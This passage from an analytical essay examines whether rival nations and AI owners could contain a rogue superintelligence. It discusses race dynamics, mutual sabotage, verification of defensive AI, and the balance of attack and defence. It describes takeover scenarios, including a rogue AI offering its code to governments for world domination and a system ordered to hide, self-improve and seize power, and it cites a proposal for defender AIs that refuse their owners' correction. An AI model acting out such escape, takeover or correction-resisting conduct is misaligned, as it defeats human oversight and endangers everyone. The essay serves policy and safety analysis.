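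A rogue system might go further and recruit an owner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that such a system could send its source code, with engineering instructions, to governments that have little to lose, and promise them world domination. If one of the five owners accepted, the defence would lose a fifth of its strength and the rogue would gain up to 20 units. If it gained all 20, it would hold 30, and containing it would take 120, more than the other four owners have together. Only a desperate or foolish government would accept, but rivalry between owners makes such desperation more likely.

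Owners may do more damage by withholding warnings than by withholding forces, because a late warning delays the response while the rogue system is weakest. An owner that has lost control of a system should tell everyone what the system can do and where it has gone. But this would reveal how the owner's best model works and which of its networks are vulnerable, and rivals might treat the admitted failure as grounds for an attack. Most governments would want to try to fix the problem quietly first. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make this worse by encouraging secrecy and making it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety.

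They also give the best reason to think that sharing would not stop altogether. No state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, so each has an incentive to share methods for keeping such systems aligned. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The parallel is good but imperfect because, unlike a lock on a warhead, a method that makes an AI system reliably obedient also makes it a more useful weapon, and a government might hesitate to give that away. Still, general methods are much easier to share than news of a particular failure.

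### Haste

Rivalry could also increase the number of rogue systems, by tempting owners to skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum m, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

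A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − h, where h is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (h = 1), it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows how capable any team is, each team weighs two effects of cutting safety slightly. The cut raises its chance of winning, which is worth more the greater the enmity. It also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, but each of the N teams wins only one time in N, so this added risk matters less to a team when it has more rivals. The two effects balance at a safety level of m/(hN), or at complete safety if m/(hN) is above 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − m/(hN), or zero at complete safety.

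The next table gives the chance of disaster when m = 1, which means that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from least to most capable would. The percentages follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What teams know | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
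| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity helps in every case, and so does a technology in which skill matters more than risk-taking (a higher m). Adding teams usually makes things worse, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

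The surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to gamble that an ignorant team lacks. Openness may therefore not calm rival owners, though Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can prevent the trust needed for any agreement to slow down.

The model also bears on an argument for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could spend part of it on safety. The leader in the model does this when every team's capability is public, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. But leads are usually small. The gap between the top two teams averages a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five, so the risk at full enmity is 67 and 83 per cent respectively.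 Rendall and colleagues also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan because China might attack before the lead became decisive, and because they see little sign that the Trump administration would spend a lead on alignment.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas several companies in 2026 release comparable systems every few months and can learn from one another's accidents. More importantly, the model leaves out defenders. A failed AI means disaster because nobody is left to contain it, so an optimist can accept the model's account of how often rogue systems appear and still expect the other owners to stop them. But that would concede a lot, because a defence that copes with one rogue system a decade may not cope with one a month, and teams that expected others to contain their failures would have even less reason to be careful.

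Governments are also tempted to rush. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers both outcomes equally bad and cares only about its own survival, it builds. But if the Chinese government faces the same odds and reasons the same way, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses control is 19 per cent, almost as high as the 20 per cent risk each was trying to avoid.

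Katzke and Futerman think the dangers are so great that both states would prefer mutual restraint, as in the stag hunt, so they do not conclude that a race is inevitable. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and being left behind 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-ninth likely to do the same, a far lower threshold than the two-thirds in the earlier game. This result depends on governments seeing a won race as only slightly better than a lost one, and few politicians talk as if they do.

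Katzke and Futerman also point out that people who want to race assume the first superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage. Such a system would have to be stronger than every plausible coalition of armies and other AI systems, so no coalition could contain it if it went rogue. An owner who accepts this assumption cannot consistently expect the rest of the world to keep any single system in check.

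### Preventive attack

An owner that expects a rival to gain such an advantage may decide to strike first. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, calls this the path to war most relevant to the AI race. The attacker could hack a training run, cut the power to a data centre, assassinate researchers or fire missiles. According to Katzke and Futerman, a leader that cannot stop espionage loses its lead as rivals copy its work, but stopping espionage leaves rivals with no way to catch up and more reason to attack.

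Even a limited war between owners could ruin the joint defence. In the illustration, owners that can redirect three fifths of their arms contain the rogue with a margin of 17.6 units. If two of the five start fighting each other and withdraw, the remaining three can muster only 34.6 units, and the rogue escapes. The war would also probably destroy data centres, end the exchange of warnings and lead the other owners to keep more in reserve.

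Rendall and colleagues list several ways a race would raise the danger of such an attack. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and both expect to win. Faster, more automated warfare would leave less time to think, and a weaker nuclear power might be tempted to automate its decision to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, already the most likely place for a war between America and China to begin.

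They also see reasons for doubt. An attack might not stop the rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably find and destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal in a single strike, because the defender can use decoys, move its launchers at random and keep its controls off any network. If he is right, a country that loses the AI race still cannot be conquered, and has much less reason to start a war over it. Mueller adds that the Chinese government may be content to let the Americans develop the technology first and then make better use of it. But he stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail could still attack.

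Rendall and colleagues also observe that politicians who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war to prevent it, but for the same reason will neglect the danger of rogue AI. Whatever persuades governments to build a serious joint defence may therefore also persuade them that a rival's AI programme threatens their survival, which could give them a reason to strike.

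### What rivalry adds to the defence

Optimists can reply that rivalry also improves security. Governments spend far more readily on protection against a named foreign power than against a hypothetical machine. An owner that has trained its staff to detect Chinese or American hackers, separated its critical networks and prepared backups will also be harder for a rogue AI to break into. These measures reduce what the rogue can capture, and so the strength needed to contain it. If better security kept the rogue in the illustration to 5 units, containment would take 20, and even the owners that could redirect only a fifth of their arms would succeed.

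Hardening also mostly avoids the security dilemma. Mueller notes that measures to protect an AI industry generally add little offensive power, so they give rivals little to fear, although they can be costly and inefficient. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a policy centred on resilience, modelled on the Cold War steps that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. If an owner's AI industry can ride out an attack, its rivals gain less from attacking. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats competition in AI as partly a marathon, in which the countries that best withstand accidents and misuse come out ahead. On that view, a government's spending on resilience can help it compete with its rivals while also strengthening the joint defence.

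This is the strongest case against premise E, and it suggests that the kind of arming matters more than the amount. An arms race in secure networks would help against a rogue AI, but one in ever more capable attacking systems, built in secret and in a hurry, would help only if owners could control those systems and were willing to use them against it.

### Threats of mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivalry itself can be a source of stability. They think no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and since each state can expect this, none has much to gain from trying to build one. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after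 the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

They think this balance already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and could push the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars. But they want states to maintain the balance deliberately. They say states should agree on the steps by which sabotage would escalate, build data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. States should also agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in the 1972 ABM Treaty.

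The main thing to deter is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for AI systems carrying out AI research without people. They imagine an AI researcher that works a hundred times as fast as a human and is copied ten thousand times. Even if research sped up only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and they think the likely result would be a loss of control.

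Critics have attacked nearly every part of this. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a determined racer would still have to spend heavily on protection, and that by refusing to negotiate it would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. The reply is fair, but it describes obstruction more than deterrence, because a state can still try and, if it fails, be little worse off than if it had never started.

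Others doubt that states could tell when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the proposal assumes. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, worries that a recursion might finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years, and that vague threats can work. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without giving an exact threshold, and that nobody has taken down the US power grid.

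In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney stress the ways sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence, including that the victim may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja think this misses the point, because sabotage works by disabling a project before it succeeds, whether or not the victim can identify the attacker. They are right that anonymous sabotage can do this damage, but their plan also relies on measured, escalating steps, each meant to warn the rival to stop. An owner whose training run fails for unknown reasons can't tell which of its actions provoked the sabotage, and may blame the wrong country.

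Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* later put numbers on the argument, for the case in which the United States leads and China has to decide whether to interfere. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that the Chinese government would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that China would delay the American programme by at least six months, and, if that happened, 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These figures are personal guesses, but they show how many uncertain steps even a modest delay depends on. In much of the remaining 75 per cent the two countries simply race, though it also includes the cases in which China attacks and the United States fights on.

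Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience than on threats of preventive war. The choice between these approaches matters for defence against rogue AI because mutual sabotage requires owners to stay vulnerable. Delaney notes that anyone who favours mutual sabotage should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, since weaker security lets rivals monitor and sabotage a project without missiles. A rogue AI could use the same weaknesses to steal computing power or spread. States might instead secure their software against a rogue AI and leave only the buildings exposed, since it is unlikely to have missiles of its own. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if cyberattack and covert sabotage stop working, rival owners are left with only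 missile strikes, and a balance that rests on those alone would be dangerously unstable.

### Whether sabotage restrains rogue systems or only their owners

A threat works only on someone who has something to lose and can choose to avoid the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this limit for terrorists. They write that mutual sabotage restrains what states intend, but that terrorists are less predictable, so states must keep dangerous capabilities out of their hands. By that reasoning, states can't rely on threats to restrain a rogue AI with copies in many countries either.

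Mutual sabotage can still reduce the number of rogue systems, because it affects what owners do before they lose control. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the stalemate to prevent many losses of control by discouraging owners from handing AI research over to machines. If the threat of sabotage is credible, it reduces the very danger that the race model identifies. It does nothing about a system that escapes from an ordinary commercial project that no rival thought worth attacking.

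Once a rogue AI is loose, the threats are useless, but some of the tools behind them are still useful. The first two columns below follow the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and the third describes what each step could do against a rogue AI.

| Step | Against a rival's project | Against a rogue AI at large |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and enter their devices | Could reveal a loss of control that the owner is hiding |
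| Covert sabotage | Steal a model, spoil its training, make chips fail | Too late to affect training, though a stolen copy might help defenders study the rogue |
| Open cyberattack | Disable data centres or power plants, delete code | Could shut down copies at known sites |
| Physical attack | Destroy data centres or power plants | The same, with much greater risk of war, and useless against scattered copies |
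| Wider hostilities | Attack many sites, threaten other assets | Little effect on a system that has no country to protect |

In the illustration, k is high for a rogue confined to a few large data centres and low for one spread across millions of ordinary computers, so the speed of the defence matters even more than its strength. Covert sabotage has a further drawback, since an owner that suspects a rival of planting hidden instructions in its models may not trust its defender AI when it needs it.

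Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention joint off-switches, which would let several states together disable a project. These would help more against a rogue AI than any of their other suggestions, because owners could shut down an infected site without attacking one another. Without them, an American operation against a rogue AI in a Chinese data centre would begin just like an attack on China's AI programme, and the Chinese government would have to decide which it was while its machines were failing.

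## Whether a rival can tell a defensive AI system from an offensive one

According to premise C of the objection, rivals cannot tell whether an owner means its defender AI for defence or for attack. How far this is true depends on whether they want to know what the model can do, what tools and access its owner has given it, what it is doing on the network, or what the owner intends.

### Capabilities, access, behaviour and intentions

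Capabilities are the easiest to measure, at least when a rival can get hold of the model. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Such a score indicates how much damage a model could do, but it does not separate defence from attack, because both draw on much the same skill and a system cannot reliably close a way into a network that it cannot recognise.

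That skill becomes a threat when the AI has access to a target's network. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. A defender AI that cannot reach beyond its owner's network is a fortress in Jervis's sense, even if it would be dangerous with wider access. But the owner can change its permissions in minutes, and a rival watching from outside would not see the change.

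A rival can observe an AI system's behaviour without the owner's help, since network operators keep records of what reaches their machines. But a rescue and an attack both begin with entering a network quietly and looking around, and by the time they differ, an attacker may have done its damage.

The owner's intentions are the hardest to judge, because no test of the model reveals them. A rival has to infer them from the owner's past conduct and what the owner has been willing to give up.

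A government that cannot see the owner's intentions or the system's permissions will judge the system by what it can see, which is often a capability score. Capability scores are the weakest evidence of a system's purpose, so a very capable defensive AI is likely to look threatening even when its owner has restricted what it can do.

### Which technologies states have managed to limit

Almost every weapon relies on technology that also has civilian uses, yet states have agreed to limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), attribute much of the difference to two features of the technology.

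They define *distinguishability* as how easily military uses can be told from civilian ones. It is high when the two look different, are developed and deployed differently, and take a long time to convert from one to the other. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It matters because inspectors checking one thing also see whatever surrounds it. Inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspecting a drone factory may reveal how the country makes much of its other equipment.

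An arms control agreement has to let each side detect cheating without exposing too many of its secrets. The parties need more information when a technology's uses are hard to tell apart, and that information is more dangerous to give away when the technology is highly integrated.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970, satellites before 1970 | Agreements with few or no inspections: warships, combat aircraft, tanks |
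| **They are hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspections: nuclear and chemical technology | Almost no agreements: cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 cases covering 24 technologies and judged that 23 of the cases strongly support the theory. Five technologies changed category over time, and two of them, missiles and satellites, provide the most persuasive evidence. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

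Spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to tell apart from weapons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials thought they could spot an orbiting bomb. In the following decade, spacecraft became able to dock with satellites to repair or wreck them. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that they would never use it as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal so much about American space systems that the risk might be unacceptable.

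The United States and the Soviet Union signed missile treaties in 1979 and 1987, so hostility alone cannot explain why they failed to agree on satellites. Reagan's plans for missile defences in space probably contributed, but it was also hard to prove that a docking spacecraft was not a weapon. A defender AI would pose a very similar problem. Like the spacecraft, it would have to get close to something valuable to help, and from there it could also do harm.

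Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst category. Any sign of a system's purpose would lie deep in its code, which states will not want to show anyone because armies and companies will use AI for nearly everything. This forecast goes somewhat beyond their evidence. They left out technologies, such as electricity, that merely improve weapons, and AI is partly such a technology. The closest case they studied is cyber weapons, where states had considered limits but had not agreed on any.

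Their distinction also differs from Jervis's. A defender AI run by an army is plainly military, but a rival may still not know whether it is for attack or defence. The conflict between detection and disclosure still applies, and in one respect it is worse for a defender AI, because the system contains information about where its owner is vulnerable. An inspector who learned enough to confirm its purpose might also learn how to defeat it. Premise C can therefore be true even of a system that an inspector could fully understand from the inside, if the owner dares not let anyone look. Inspection methods that reveal less would help with that part of the problem.

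When a technology is this hard to limit, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with it instead of what they possess. Owners of AI systems could agree, for example, that no system may enter another country's networks without consent. Each could check its own network records for violations, but only after an intrusion. But the rule would also forbid a defender from chasing a rogue system across a border. The owners could write an exception for this, but an attacker could claim it too.

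### Where a general model becomes readable

Hickey (2024), who works at OpenAI, asks in *The GPT Dilemma* at which stage between the data centre and the battlefield an observer could separate civilian from military use of a general AI model. Hickey thinks this question has to come before Jervis's question of whether a rival can tell defence from offence. An observer may be able to find out whether an army uses a warehouse full of chips, even though nobody can say whether the warehouse is offensive or defensive.

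A rival can learn little about a model's purpose from the algorithms, training data and computing power used to build it. Hickey rates the distinguishability of algorithms as very low and that of training data as low. Computing power rates slightly higher, because a large training run needs enough electricity and cooling for satellites to detect. But detecting the run doesn't show what the model is for, since the same chips can be used to simulate the climate or plan a war.

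Defensive and offensive systems become harder to tell apart as training makes models more capable. A narrow system that steers cars can do harm in only one area, but a model that can plan, write code and analyse documents is useful to both a logistics company and a general staff. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on specialised data, can turn a civilian model into a military one for far less than the cost of the original training, so conversion is fast in the terms of *Dual Use Deception*.

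A rival can more easily tell a defensive AI system from an offensive one when the owner builds the model into a physical system. Hickey rates hardware as highly distinguishable and software as moderately so. His example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but is poor at stopping longer-range ones. By his account, Vladimir Putin supported a plan to deploy it in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would do little against Russian missiles and was evidently meant to stop Iran's. But Russian officials later objected to land-based versions in Romania and Poland, partly because they believed the launchers could also fire cruise missiles.

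Hickey concludes that states would do better to limit weapons platforms than the models inside them. This is sensible advice for drones and missiles, but a defender AI works entirely in software on ordinary computers. It therefore has no weapons platform, the one component that outsiders can assess with confidence.

### Five tasks, from the least to the most threatening

A rival may learn more from the tasks an owner gives a defender AI than from the model itself. Of the likely tasks, patching the owner's code is the easiest to recognize as defensive, followed by monitoring the owner's networks, finding flaws in widely used software, pursuing a rogue system on foreign machines and, last, seizing computing power.

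Patching changes only the owner's own systems, so rivals can hardly object to it. It can still be somewhat unclear whether an AI system is defensive, because most organisations run the same operating systems and software libraries. If an American agency's defensive AI finds a flaw in the agency's servers, Chinese servers probably have it too. Until the agency reports the flaw to the software's maker, it knows a way into both countries' servers.

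Monitoring would be almost as harmless if everyone agreed on where a network ends. But large American cloud companies rent servers to customers worldwide, and a system that searches every machine for traces of a rogue AI also has access to foreign customers' data. Those customers' governments could not verify that it was searching only for rogue systems.

Finding flaws in widely used software could serve defense or offense equally well. The maker can use the discovery to repair the program, and an attacker can use it to break into any copy that hasn't been repaired, so the effect depends on whom the finder tells. Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that drew a Chinese response in 2026, is best known for this kind of work. A rival can count the flaws that a system's owner reports but not the ones it keeps secret, so it can't distinguish an owner that finds 1,000 and reports 900 from one that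 finds 900 and reports them all. Chinese officials also seem to regard finding flaws as a middle case. Export rules they proposed in October 2026 would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware but only restrict tools that search for vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

A defender AI that pursues a rogue system abroad has to behave much like a spy. It enters without permission, hides to avoid alerting the rogue, and perhaps stays for weeks in case the rogue returns. Hickey notes that a state may penetrate a network for defensive reasons and later use the same access to attack. The host could examine what the defender had changed, but the defender's owner could not prove that the defender had copied nothing. An invitation would make a great difference, because the host could then watch and limit the operation.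 Owners would have to agree on the terms in advance, since few governments would issue an invitation during an emergency.

Of a defensive system's tasks, seizing computing power is the hardest to explain. A defender might take over foreign data centres to keep a rogue AI from using them, or to gain the strength to fight it. But the rogue would want the same machines, so an observer could easily mistake the defender for a second rogue. Whatever its purpose, the seizure immediately strengthens one owner at another's expense. Switching the machines off would alarm the victim less than running the defender's software on them. Handing them back would be good evidence of a defensive purpose, but the victim would have decided how to respond long before then.

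The order mostly reflects whose machines the defender touches and how much control it takes. This is a problem for the optimist, because stopping a rogue system that has spread abroad requires the more threatening tasks. An owner could limit its defender to the first two tasks and alarm hardly anyone, but it would then have to rely on every other owner to deal with the rogue at home. Even that limit would be hard to demonstrate, since one general model could carry out all five tasks, and a rival that sees it patching code learns little about what it will do later.

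### Missile defence

Missile shields frightened both superpowers in the 1960s because each relied for its safety on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A shield easily passes Jervis's test for a defensive weapon, since it cannot enter the enemy's land. But a shield too weak to stop a full-scale attack might stop the few missiles the victim had left after a surprise strike, and so make such a strike more tempting.

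Figures in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), by Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defence, show how strong this effect could be. McNamara said that the United States had more than 2,200 nuclear weapons on alert, and that 400 could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A Soviet shield facing all 2,200 would have to stop more than 1,800 to keep the number getting through below 400. If a surprise attack had already destroyed four fifths of the American weapons, the shield would have to stop only 41 of the remaining 440, fewer than one in ten.

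McNamara did not think that the Soviet Union could carry out such an attack or was seriously trying to gain the ability. But he called its aims "in a sense" irrelevant, because the United States had to prepare for the worst plausible case and would keep its ability to retaliate regardless. On this reasoning, even correctly reading a rival's intentions does nothing to slow an arms race.

McNamara expected Soviet planners to think the same way. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he argued that an American shield would force the Soviet Union to add offensive missiles, leaving the United States no safer from attack and facing about as much damage if war came. One American estimate assumed that the United States built a $10 billion shield, the Soviets did not respond, and the United States then struck first. Under those assumptions, 70 million Soviet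 citizens and only 15 million Americans would die. No Soviet government could accept that, however sincerely Washington described the shield as protection. In the San Francisco speech, which appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he called this pattern the nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon". The United States reacted to Soviet defences too, and *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, an American planning memorandum, timed the development of devices for getting past those defences to their progress.

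A state that builds a defence may not see that it can be destabilising. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilising. Kosygin, whose country was already deploying its own, was bemused, according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021).

In San Francisco, McNamara argued against a heavy missile shield, then announced a "thin" one directed at China. Moscow might have tolerated that purpose, but Rostow (1967), in a *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, had pointed out the month before that the system would also give America's Minuteman missiles significant protection against a Soviet attack. The thin version would protect 15 or 25 cities and the thick one 25 or 50, according to the Office of the Historian,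 so a shield around 25 cities could be a complete thin system or half of a thick one. Halperin (2011), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, treats the speech as a puzzle and looks to bureaucratic and domestic politics for the explanation. A Soviet analyst might therefore have been mistaken to search the hardware for a strategic purpose.

The superpowers solved part of the problem with the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited each side to two missile defense sites with at most 100 interceptors at each. Both could check compliance with their own satellites because large radars and launchers are hard to hide. Being able to recognize a missile defense did not reassure either side, but it made a limit enforceable. A defensive AI system would have no radar or launcher for satellites to photograph, so a similar limit would be harder to enforce.

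A rival that drew the same inference about AI would worry even about an owner using AI to patch its own networks, because an owner whose networks nobody could penetrate could attack other networks without fear of retaliation in kind. The worry would be milder than in 1967, since a nuclear-armed rival would still have its missiles. It would become acute if the owner's AI also seemed able to find those missiles or interfere with the systems that launch them.

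### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI has tried the opposite approach, weakening a model's offensive abilities and announcing the change. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, after removing material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. The company said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reported.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version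 on 81 per cent and the earlier K3 on 33.3 per cent.

Moonshot traced the rise in the score since K3 to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later training, and it removed both. The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the score still rose by about 48 points, compared with the roughly 57 it would have gained without them. Most of the gain apparently came with ordinary programming skill. Hickey proposed comparing how much military ability improves for each improvement in civilian ability, and judged the ratio to be low in 2024, but for hacking it now looks high.

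A rival can learn a fair amount about capability from this release. The American government can test the model itself with the weights, which Moonshot promised to publish by 4 November. It cannot check the size of the reduction this way, because Moonshot did not release the version without the cuts. It also cannot tell what happened to that version or whether the Chinese government has a copy. Anyone who downloads the released model can try to restore the missing capability by fine-tuning it on hacking data.

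The comparison with K3 also shows how quickly an assessment of a model goes out of date. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more training. Moonshot released it only three months after the British and American finding that K3 was far behind, and it more than doubled K3's score on Moonshot's own test. K3's low score was not a sign of restraint in any case. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the score to American allegations that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model.

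The cuts are some evidence of Moonshot's intentions, but not strong evidence. By the logic of Kydd's model, restraint is informative when a hostile owner would not have bothered to fake it, and Moonshot gave up fairly little. The released model still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Moonshot also had reason to look responsible, because the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. But it accepted a lower hacking score than the 85.7 per cent it measured for an open model from its competitor DeepSeek, and it published figures that show how much dangerous ability remained. American officials could reasonably infer that Moonshot would rather not arm criminals with its best hacking model, but they could infer almost nothing about what China's security services have.

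## Whether attack or defence has the advantage

An owner whose defences are likely to hold can wait and see, even when it cannot tell what a rival's AI system is for. Strong defences also make a rogue AI easier to contain, because it has fewer sources of money and computing power when banks and power companies can protect themselves. If attack is stronger, owners have reason to arm against any rival they are unsure of, and the aligned majority needs a wider margin over the rogue, which raises Barak's safe ratio. An advantage for attack therefore tends to weaken both the hope that rivals will show restraint and the hope that they will contain a rogue.

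The balance between attack and defence also affects what defender AIs have to do. When patching and monitoring fail, defenders have to pursue the rogue AI on foreign machines or prevent anyone from building it. An advantage for attack therefore makes defenders behave more like attackers, which pushes owners towards the worst of Jervis's four worlds, where attack is stronger and offensive and defensive postures look alike.

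Between rival owners, a very large advantage for attack can be less harmful than a moderate one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* analyses a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then need large forces to deter each other and the wars that still break out are big. A very large advantage for attack makes war likely, but the wars are shorter and less damaging. This benefit does not extend to conflict with a rogue AI, because a quick and easy victory for the rogue would be a disaster.

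### Why good systems might lose

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argued that powerful, well-behaved systems would often fail to stop bad ones. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has roughly the range of abilities of a person.) Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may be short of resources, and people may not trust even a good system enough to let it act forcefully. Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem.

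The remedies Byrnes thought might work are drastic. Someone could forcibly prevent everyone from building AGI, entrust the defence to friendly systems that no longer accept correction from their owners, or build an enormous defence after a catastrophe. Rival owners would find any of these alarming. A state that enforced a worldwide ban, for example, would need access to every other state's data centres. So if he is right that attack has the advantage, these remedies would also worsen the security dilemma.

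Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, is just as worried, although he assumes that developers succeed in building systems that follow orders. As more owners acquire self-improving systems, he expects that one of them will eventually tell its system to hide, improve itself and take over. Without having to defeat anyone's network security, the system could set up automated factories underground, or even away from Earth, and use them to increase its intelligence until it had a weapon that its rivals could not stop. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, and thinks that whoever attacks first will probably win. He fears that the first attacker will be the worst of the owners, because decent people hesitate to risk mass killing.

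One reader objected that if a first strike is so effective, a responsible owner could use one to stop anybody else from building such systems. Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve both purposes, but replied that such a strike could be bloody, so a responsible owner might delay until a less scrupulous one had acted. An advantage for attack does not favour rogue AIs in particular, but the aligned majority could benefit from it only by striking before anyone had done anything wrong, and other owners could hardly tell that from a bid for domination.

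Defenders also have to succeed everywhere. After trying to kill Margaret Thatcher and most of her cabinet in the Brighton hotel bombing of 1984, the IRA warned that it had to be lucky only once, while its targets would have to be lucky always. The single-domain argument is the same reasoning applied to AI. If attack beats defence in one domain, and victory there is enough for a takeover, then good defences in all the other domains would not prevent it.

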